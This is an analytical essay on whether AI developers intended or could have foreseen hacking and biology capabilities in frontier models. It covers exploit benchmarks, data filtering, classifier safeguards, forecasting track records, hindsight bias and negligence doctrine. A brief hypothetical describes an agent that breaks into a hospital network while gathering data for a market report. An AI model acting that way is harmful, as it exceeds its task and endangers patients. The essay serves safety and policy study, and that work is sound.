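But a sharp rise does not require targeted training. An exploit often fails if any one of its steps fails. If a model gets each step of a 20-step exploit right 75 percent of the time, it will complete the exploit in about 0.3 percent of attempts. If general training raises the per-step rate to 95 percent, it will succeed in about 36 percent. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the example shows how a moderate general improvement could look like a new skill.

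Anthropic's later models provide better evidence. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, states that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, goes further and states that Anthropic intentionally avoided training both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on such tasks. This is a stronger claim than the one about Mythos Preview, because a company can avoid "explicitly" training a skill and still include some relevant tasks in training. Anthropic also attributed whatever hacking skill Claude Sonnet 5 has to its general capabilities, "rather than targeted training".

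Anthropic's most capable hacking models are described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September. Neither card includes such a statement in its training description or its introduction to the cybersecurity results. This omission does not show that Anthropic trained the models on hacking. All four models in the table took the same Firefox test with safeguards switched off.

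| Model | What Anthropic stated about cybersecurity training | Working exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Intentionally avoided it | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Intentionally avoided it | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No statement in the places described above | 221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No statement in the places described above | 245 |

If Anthropic's account of Opus 5 is accurate, a model's success rate on this test can rise sixfold without any deliberate hacking practice. The same thing happened on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits there, and Opus 5 produced 99. This makes Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview more plausible and weakens the argument that only targeted training could explain such a jump.

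The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 supports the other side. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4 percent of targets and Mythos 5 in 80 percent, but Opus 5 took full control of only four targets, while Mythos 5 took control of 13. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi says Opus 5 is weaker at exploitation partly because it lacked cybersecurity training. This would make sense if finding flaws comes with general programming ability while exploiting them takes practice.

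However, the two models differ in other ways, and nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effects. The gap also depends on the test, since the AI Security Institute found that an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in its simulated network attacks. Opus 5's training data also included text generated by other models. If any of those models was good at hacking, Opus 5 could have picked up part of the skill from its text without practising it.

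Comparisons with other companies' models do not settle whether a capability was aimed at. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in the institute's tests, and that the institute regards such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress. But OpenAI could have trained its model on hacking tasks too. And in Anthropic's own ExploitBench runs, Mythos Preview reached 69 percent of the available milestones and GPT-5.5 only 34 percent.

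Anthropic could do a lot to resolve the dispute by publishing how many of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning tasks rewarded exploiting a flaw. It could also publish the hacking scores of successive snapshots of the model. A steady rise alongside programming scores would support Anthropic's account, while a jump soon after a batch of security tasks would support the rival one. The cleanest experiment would be to repeat the reinforcement learning from the same starting model without the security-related tasks. Researchers could run a cheaper version on a model with public weights, but this would show only what general training can do, not what Anthropic did.

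If Anthropic considers the task list too sensitive to publish, it could show the list to auditors. When it attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large overall gains to specific advances by its human researchers, it similarly gave outside reviewers details that it did not publish.

Anthropic's statement is so far the only direct evidence about how it trained Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer. The case against that statement is an inference from test scores, and Opus 5 has weakened that inference. It is therefore reasonable to accept provisionally that Anthropic did not aim for the hacking ability, though some of the model's programming tasks may have taught parts of it.

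### Removing a capability on purpose

Developers can also try to keep a capability out of a model. They can filter the training data, leave out tasks that would exercise the skill, or try to remove the skill from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. Filtering added less than one percent to the computing needed for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after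 training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering is less protective when a model can search the web.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic had a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which eliminated about a third of the model's advantage over the 25 percent expected from guessing. They found no significant loss on useful tasks such as coding.

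Both experiments removed specialised knowledge that appears in fairly few documents. Hacking is harder to isolate because much of it is reading code closely, noticing mistakes and trying things until one works. A model needs to do all of this to be a good programmer.

Anthropic has tried to hold back hacking ability while other skills grow. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It did not say in the announcement how it did this, how much hacking ability the model lost, or whether other skills suffered. Opus 4.7 is worse at hacking than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so comparing the two does not show whether the effort worked.

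Anthropic avoided cybersecurity training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet Opus 5 was far better at writing exploits. Leaving those tasks out may have kept Opus 5 below Mythos 5 in this skill, but it did not stop the skill from growing.

Developers can instead block requests, which leaves the capability in the model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but adds classifiers, programs that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. These classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench. For Opus 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to let people search source code for flaws, which helps programmers write safer software, but to block requests to write exploits. Filtering the training data could not separate these uses as precisely.

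### When leaving a capability in is a choice

If a developer could have removed a dangerous capability and did not, critics can argue that it chose to leave the capability in. "We did not aim for it" would then sound like a landlord's claim that he never aimed to have a broken stair that he knew about and could have fixed.

This argument applies only if the developer expected the capability or found it before release, and if a removal method works on a model of that size without unacceptable drawbacks. The experiments make it fairly plausible that developers can remove specialised knowledge about biological weapons this way, although the models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than today's leading ones. Nobody has publicly shown that a developer can remove most of a model's hacking skill and keep it excellent at programming. A developer can still choose not to add hacking practice to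 training, so one that does add it is responsible for choosing whatever extra skill results. A related question in product liability law is whether a safer design was available.

A developer that could remove a capability may leave it in without aiming for it. Developer B might skip a filter because it is expensive or because it would make the model worse at repairing software. B would then have accepted the capability, and would need a good enough reason for doing so. But if B skipped the filter because it wanted to sell the hacking skill to security firms, it would be keeping the skill on purpose, and its position would be much closer to A's. Because the same decision can reflect either an aim or only acceptance, outsiders would learn more from records of why a company rejected a filter than from the fact that it did.

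Trying to remove a capability is good evidence that the developer did not want it in that model, but it also shows that the developer expected it to appear. After Opus 4.7, Anthropic could plausibly say that it had not aimed for hacking ability in its Opus models, but not that the ability was a surprise.

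## How far capabilities can be foreseen

Whether a developer could have foreseen a skill such as hacking depends on what it was trying to predict. It may be able to predict its next model's average performance but not whether the model will have a particular dangerous skill. It may also be sure that the skill is coming but be wrong by many months about when.

### Average performance and particular skills

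Developers are best at predicting a model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent.

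A developer can train some small models, fit a curve to their results, and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger one. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company used this method to predict the model's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

But a low loss is not itself dangerous, and we can't tell from it which skills the model will have, as Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion-weight version 8 percent, and the 175-billion-weight version 80 percent. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the largest one to do so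 well.

Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous skills generally emerged this way, developers could often truthfully say that they could not have foreseen them.

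### How a choice of measure can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in models' abilities come from how researchers score the tests. If an arithmetic test accepts only perfect answers, a model that gets most of the digits right scores zero, the same as one that guesses.

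A task with many steps, such as writing an exploit, creates the same problem if the tester counts only complete successes. If the task has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task | Chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
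| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 34.9% | under 0.1% |

Improving a model's success rate per step from 50 to 70 percent raises its success rate on the whole task by less than 3 percentage points, while improving it from 70 to 90 percent adds 32 points. A tester who made 100 attempts with the model that succeeds at 50 percent per step would probably conclude that it could not do the task at all.

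Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, and the sharp jump in scores between smaller and larger models became a fairly smooth rise. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two scoring methods. One accepted only an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first.

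This weakens the claim that skills arrive without warning, but it does not make the jumps harmless. If a harmful task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets nine right still fails, so the danger can rise as suddenly as in the right-hand rows of such a calculation. But if the developer could have measured the steps, it could have seen the rise coming, and this weakens the excuse that the jump was unforeseeable.

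A developer can measure the steps only if it knows what they are. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Opus 4.6's rare successes at exploiting Firefox were a warning of this kind. If writing an exploit took ten equally difficult steps, a success rate of half a percent would mean that the model already got each step right about 59 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would succeed in about a third of attempts.

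### Recent trends and departures from them

Forecasters now mostly extrapolate from the test results of successive models. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

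The pace of AI progress is easier to establish than the level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

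Even people who know the data well have trouble predicting how far capabilities will have advanced by a given date. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated that Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would pass 100 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is much closer to her January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

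Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, and has risen by about 14 points a year since. A developer who had fitted a line to the earlier models' scores would have badly underestimated the later ones, because the training method changed.

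Claude Fable 5.2 also beat the newer trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174 in November, when the previous record was 169. Claude Fable 5 had scored about 162 in June. At the trend's rate of 14 points a year, the expected score in November was about 168, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months early. Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that this was one data point, and the 90 percent interval around Fable 5's score extends about three points on each side. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within days, which makes a fluke less likely.

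An overall score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily and developers have deliberately pushed for progress. It is also easy to check whether a break-in succeeded, so a developer would have had some reason to expect hacking to improve quickly, whether or not it trained models to hack.

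The record for hacking is shorter. On expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks 2.8 times as long, and the second would make them 5.9 times as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

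Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates how far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was in hacking ability. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and compared the results with a straight line fitted to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An early snapshot of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, so Anthropic may have been able to see part of the rise in capability before it announced the model.

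Epoch AI found no such clear jump in finding flaws. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million worth of model use, so people may have searched much harder. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A developer that had forecast "hacking" as one skill could have been about right on finding flaws but predicted exploiting them seven months too late.

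Critics doubt that these tests show what models can do outside them. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 33 times longer than those OpenAI finds in its own research work and 41 times longer than Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of these top-scoring models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These findings are a good reason not to read a test score as a forecast of harm. But Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in real browsers and operating systems, so for hacking, the trend reflected an ability that works outside the test.

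### How forecasts of dangerous skills turned out

Trends help show what was foreseeable only if people knew about them and believed them at the time. Studies that compare forecasts recorded in advance with what happened give a better idea of what an informed person could have expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from a 2022 tournament of 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). Superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent, and domain experts 8.6 percent, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they did, in July 2025. Across the Olympiad and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and domain experts 24.6 percent.

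The institute could score 38 questions, some of them on other subjects such as climate technology. Across all 38, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. Extrapolating from test results is therefore a respectable method for a developer to use, and expert disbelief is probably not a good reason to dismiss the trend.

Forecasts about biology were less accurate. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

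The experts took the danger of this skill seriously. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match the virologists. Even so, their forecast of when AI would reach that level was off by at least five years.

A later study found that forecasters had instead overestimated what novices could do with language models. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, including some without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of those with models to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2 percent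 did, compared with 6.6 percent of those without models, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 percent, while superforecasters expected 16 percent.

These results are compatible, because troubleshooting an experiment on paper is different from getting a beginner to carry one out. Informed people underestimated how well the models would do on the test and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. A developer that had relied on expert opinion could have been unprepared for the capability and, a few months later, have overestimated what it let novices do.

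Developers could make better forecasts by learning from experiments on older models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting uplift, meaning how much a model increases people's ability to do something harmful, with the regression U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ. Each B is a score on a public test, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier experiments with people. The weights for biology and hacking would differ, since a test that predicts uplift in one may not predict it in the other. A developer could then make a dated, checkable forecast for each new model without running another months-long study. The forecast would be least reliable when the developer needs it most, which is when a new model scores far above all the models in the earlier experiments.

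### Not knowing and not looking

By March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a careful developer with a model like Opus 4.6 could have known that general capability scores were rising steadily, that hacking skill was rising faster than earlier estimates had suggested, and that its own model occasionally wrote working exploits. It should have expected one of its next few models to write them reliably, though it could not have been confident that the next one would.

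Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, and Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead in general ability. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that a developer should have its safeguards ready at least half a year before the trend implies it will need them. For a skill without a good series of test results, such as the virology skill, an error of several years was possible.

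A developer usually knows more than the public trend shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. A company that knows its own progress has about doubled in speed cannot reasonably base its plans on the earlier public trend.

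Companies behind the leaders can forecast capabilities even more easily, because they can look at what the leaders' models already do. AISI found that the best models with publicly available weights trailed the leading ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months in early and mid-2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, one such model, GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

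All this assumes that the developer tested for the capability. A company that tested its models carefully and extrapolated honestly, but whose forecast was still wrong by seven months, did not know when the capability would arrive. A company that counted only complete break-ins, and was reassured when it found none, could have known if its logs showed the model getting further each time. A company that never tested for hacking made no forecast, so it cannot explain its failure as a forecasting error.

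Whether a capability was foreseeable has to depend on what the developer could have found out at reasonable cost, as well as what it knew. Otherwise a company could make its model's skills less foreseeable, and answer for less, by avoiding tests. Smith's doctor likewise answers for not reading the journal. Running existing hacking tests on snapshots of a model is cheap compared with training it, although a poorly run test can miss much of what the model can do.

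Choosing a test once isn't enough either, because models can reach its maximum score. In June 2026, Epoch AI could still use ExploitBench to tell strong models apart. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 100 percent on it. A developer that kept using that test would see no further rise in scores, however much its models improved.

### Judging foresight after the harm

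Courts, journalists and the public usually ask what a developer should have foreseen only after something has gone wrong. Knowing the outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

*Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Baruch Fischhoff, 1975) showed that people judged an outcome more likely when they were told it had happened. Participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some were not told how the war ended and estimated the probability of each outcome. Others were told that a particular outcome had occurred and then estimated how likely each had been, given the events described. On average, those who did not know the ending gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, while those told the British had won gave it about 57 percent.

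The effect also appeared for outcomes that had not happened. People told that the Gurkhas won rated that result about 38 percent likely, compared with 21 percent among people told nothing. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether the same thing happens when people judge negligence, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Participants considered whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood. One group heard the evidence as if at a planning hearing before any flood, and decided whether the risk justified the expense. Another heard matching evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent not to pay. The threshold in both cases was a 10 percent chance of a flood.

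Only 24 percent of the planning group wanted the operator, but 57 percent of the trial group found the city negligent for not having one. A third group also judged the case after the flood, but was told to think about how events could have turned out differently. In that group, 56 percent found the city negligent, so the instruction made almost no difference.

Most people in the mock trial condemned a decision that three-quarters of the planners would have made. The participants were not real jurors deliberating over a long case, so the size of the gap may differ in court, but there is no obvious reason why judgments about AI would be exempt from this effect. Superforecasters had given AI systems about a one-in-forty chance of winning Olympiad gold, but now that AI has won it, it is easy to think anyone could have predicted it.

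Warning people about hindsight did not help much, so it is better to rely on forecasts written down beforehand. Cotra's January forecast gave a number, a range and a date, so readers could later see how wrong it was. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months early is less useful, because its researchers chose the tests and drew the trend line in June, when they already knew about the jump. A developer's own predictions from before a training run would be better evidence of what it expected, if it recorded them before seeing the results.

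## Foreseeable harm in the law of negligence

A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has to pay for the injury, even though the driver did not want to hurt anyone. This is negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks, and it does not require intent to harm. A developer that never wanted its model to write exploits can be negligent if a reasonable company would have expected the model to have that skill and taken more precautions.

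In the United States, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan. Judges have made most of this law and it differs between states, so what a developer must foresee depends on the state. Courts have only recently begun to hear cases about general-purpose models, many brought by families who say that a chatbot encouraged a suicide.

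### Duty, breach and proximate cause

A plaintiff in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that the injury was closely enough connected to the breach (proximate cause). American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause (Abungu, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, 2026).

Duty is a question for the judge, and the best-known case about it is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a parcel out of the passenger's arms. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded and toppled some scales onto Helen Palsgraf, who was standing well away on the platform. Benjamin Cardozo held for the majority that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that dropping the parcel would endanger a person standing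 where she was. William Andrews, who dissented, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that a jury should decide under proximate cause whether her injury was too remote.

Their disagreement affects whether a judge or a jury decides the case, because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before a jury hears it. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage. Most states have kept it, and many of their courts look closely at whether the particular plaintiff's injury was foreseeable.

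At the breach stage, a jury decides whether the defendant was as careful as a reasonable person would have been, given how likely an injury was, how bad it could be and what precautions were available. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. In an example Abungu takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. Jurors should consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, although hindsight makes this difficult.

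To decide proximate cause, courts ask whether the injury that happened was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant should have foreseen. A developer that carelessly released a model with hacking skills could therefore be found in breach of its duty but avoid paying damages. To do so, it might persuade the jury that the harm was of an unforeseeable kind, that it came about through an unexpected chain of events, or that the victim was not foreseeably at risk.

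English law's similar approach to remote harms comes from two appeals about one fire in Sydney. In 1951, the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into the harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf, where welding sparks set it alight. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators did not have to pay for the burned wharf, even though they could have foreseen that the oil would foul it. Until then, English courts had made careless people pay for all the direct consequences of their actions.

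The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire then brought their own case, with different evidence. The judge found that a ship's engineer would have known that a fire was possible, though very unlikely. In 1966 the Privy Council held the operators liable, because stopping the spill would have been easy and would have cost them nothing. In the earlier case, proving that the fire was foreseeable would have made the wharf owners' own workers look careless, since they were doing the welding. Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable thus depends partly on what the parties are able and willing to prove. In a case about an AI model, much of that evidence would be in the developer's test results and internal messages.

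### The Hand formula

The second *Wagon Mound* decision weighed a small risk against a precaution that cost nothing. The American judge Learned Hand had already put this kind of reasoning into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

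B < P × L.

Suppose a model in training has a 5 percent chance of developing a capability that leads to a $2 billion loss for other people, and testing and safeguards that would prevent the loss cost $40 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million, so the developer is negligent if it does not spend the $40 million. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $10 million and the developer may decline to spend the money. The expected loss equals the cost of prevention when the chance is 2 percent. Whether the developer aimed for the capability matters only because aiming for it makes it more likely.

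But the developer does not have to pay for testing and safeguards together. Suppose the 0.5 percent is the product of a 10 percent chance that the model has the capability and a 5 percent chance that the capability, if present and unguarded, leads to the loss. A reliable test costs $3 million and the safeguards cost $37 million. If the developer tests first and pays for safeguards only if the test finds the capability, its expected cost is 3 + 0.1 × 37 = $6.7 million. This is less than the expected loss of $10 million, so a developer that does not test is negligent, even though the risk is too small to justify paying for safeguards without a test.

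Real safeguards also tend to reduce a risk without removing it. If the $40 million safeguard only cut the chance of the loss from 5 percent to 3.5 percent, it would prevent an expected $30 million of harm, so the formula would not require it.

The formula gives equal weight to a dollar the developer spends and a dollar a stranger loses. Gregory Keating, a tort scholar whom Abungu cites, thinks this is wrong for physical injuries, because they damage a person's basic ability to act. He argues that people should avert such injuries as far as they reasonably can, even when further precautions cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. On his view, a developer might owe more care than the formula requires when the harm is death rather than lost data.

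P can also be hard to estimate. Superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates of AI's chance of winning Olympiad gold differed almost fourfold, and a difference that large could decide many cases. Juries rarely attempt the calculation. Under California's standard instruction, they just decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

L also leaves out some losses, because courts count only those for which the law gives a remedy. Negligence law broadly protects people from physical injury and property damage, but it protects them from purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If an AI sales agent defrauds customers because its developer was careless, the customers may have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap with a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person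 did them.

### How broadly to describe the harm

To estimate P, one must first decide which event it is the probability of. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect data for a market report. The agent breaks into a hospital's network through an unknown flaw in the hospital's booking software, and a patient dies because the staff cannot open her records. Her family's lawyer will accurately describe this as an agent hurting someone, and argue that anybody could have foreseen it. The developer's lawyer will describe it, also accurately, as an agent using this flaw to enter this hospital for a market report, and argue that nobody could have foreseen that.

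Courts have often accepted the broader description of the harm. Abungu cites a New York case from 1938 in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because the workmen should have foreseen burns, even though they could not have foreseen an explosion.

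But these cases do not establish how broad the description should be. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) calls foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" in practice. Courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay for it.

A better approach is to start from the precaution the developer should have taken. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. If the developer should have confined its agent to approved websites, the particular flaw makes no difference, because that precaution would have kept the agent out of every hospital. If only repairing the booking software could have prevented the death, the developer would have needed to know about the flaw, and the narrow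 description is fairer. "The agent hurt someone" is too broad because no precaution follows from it.

*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes asking whether each party behaved responsibly given what it knew about the AI system's tendencies. This avoids some of the argument about how to describe the accident, though a court would still have to take into account what the company could have found out at reasonable cost.

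### When a criminal misuses the model

A developer that foresaw a dangerous capability may still argue that the criminal who used it is responsible for the harm. Courts used to accept this kind of argument more readily. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that another person's misuse relieves the defendant of liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies will find that hard to show, because many of them have publicly acknowledged that criminals may misuse their models. A developer that failed to install a safeguard against criminal misuse also cannot easily excuse itself by pointing to that misuse.

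The victim must still prove that reasonable care would have made a difference. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without properly testing it for misuse or giving it effective safeguards. A criminal uses it to create a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company could plausibly be liable, but their example assumes that the criminal could not have made the worm without the model, or with a well-guarded version of it. If the criminal could easily have used another company's model instead, the victim would have a weaker case.

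Judges also limit liability for misuse that is plainly foreseeable. Car dealers can expect some customers to drive without a licence, but courts have held that dealers have no duty to check whether customers have one. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Any developer could foresee that a few learners will turn to crime, yet it seems wrong to hold the developer liable just because its model taught one of them.

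Courts have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for crimes committed with their products, and in 2005 Congress protected them from most such lawsuits. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI is different because developers can build safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. Safeguards can only partly separate good uses from bad ones in hacking. Opus 5's classifiers, for example, still let people search source code for flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

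### Opacity as a design choice

Some scholars doubt that courts can apply foreseeability to AI at all. Yavar Bathaee points out that models can find solutions that no person would think of, and asks how a reasonable person could foresee what the model's own builders cannot. If courts accepted this argument, a developer could escape liability because its model was hard to understand.

Abungu replies that developers choose to build models that are hard to understand. Engineers always decide which parts of a problem to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. An AI developer specifies a reward but not how the model should obtain it. Developers could use systems whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees, but they prefer large neural networks because these perform better. Abungu calls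 such decisions abstraction choices, and argues that developers should not benefit in court from unpredictability they accepted in exchange for performance.

Abungu argues that a developer can be careless even if the whole industry builds models this way. Hand took the same view of common practice in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though few owners supplied radios at the time.

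The objection that developers have no real alternative is harder to answer. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so a developer that wants to avoid opacity would have to build something much less capable, or nothing. Building an opaque system is still a choice, but the fact that developers chose it does not make any particular harm easier to predict. Abungu's argument is therefore a better reason for making developers bear the risk of surprises than for thinking they could have foreseen them.

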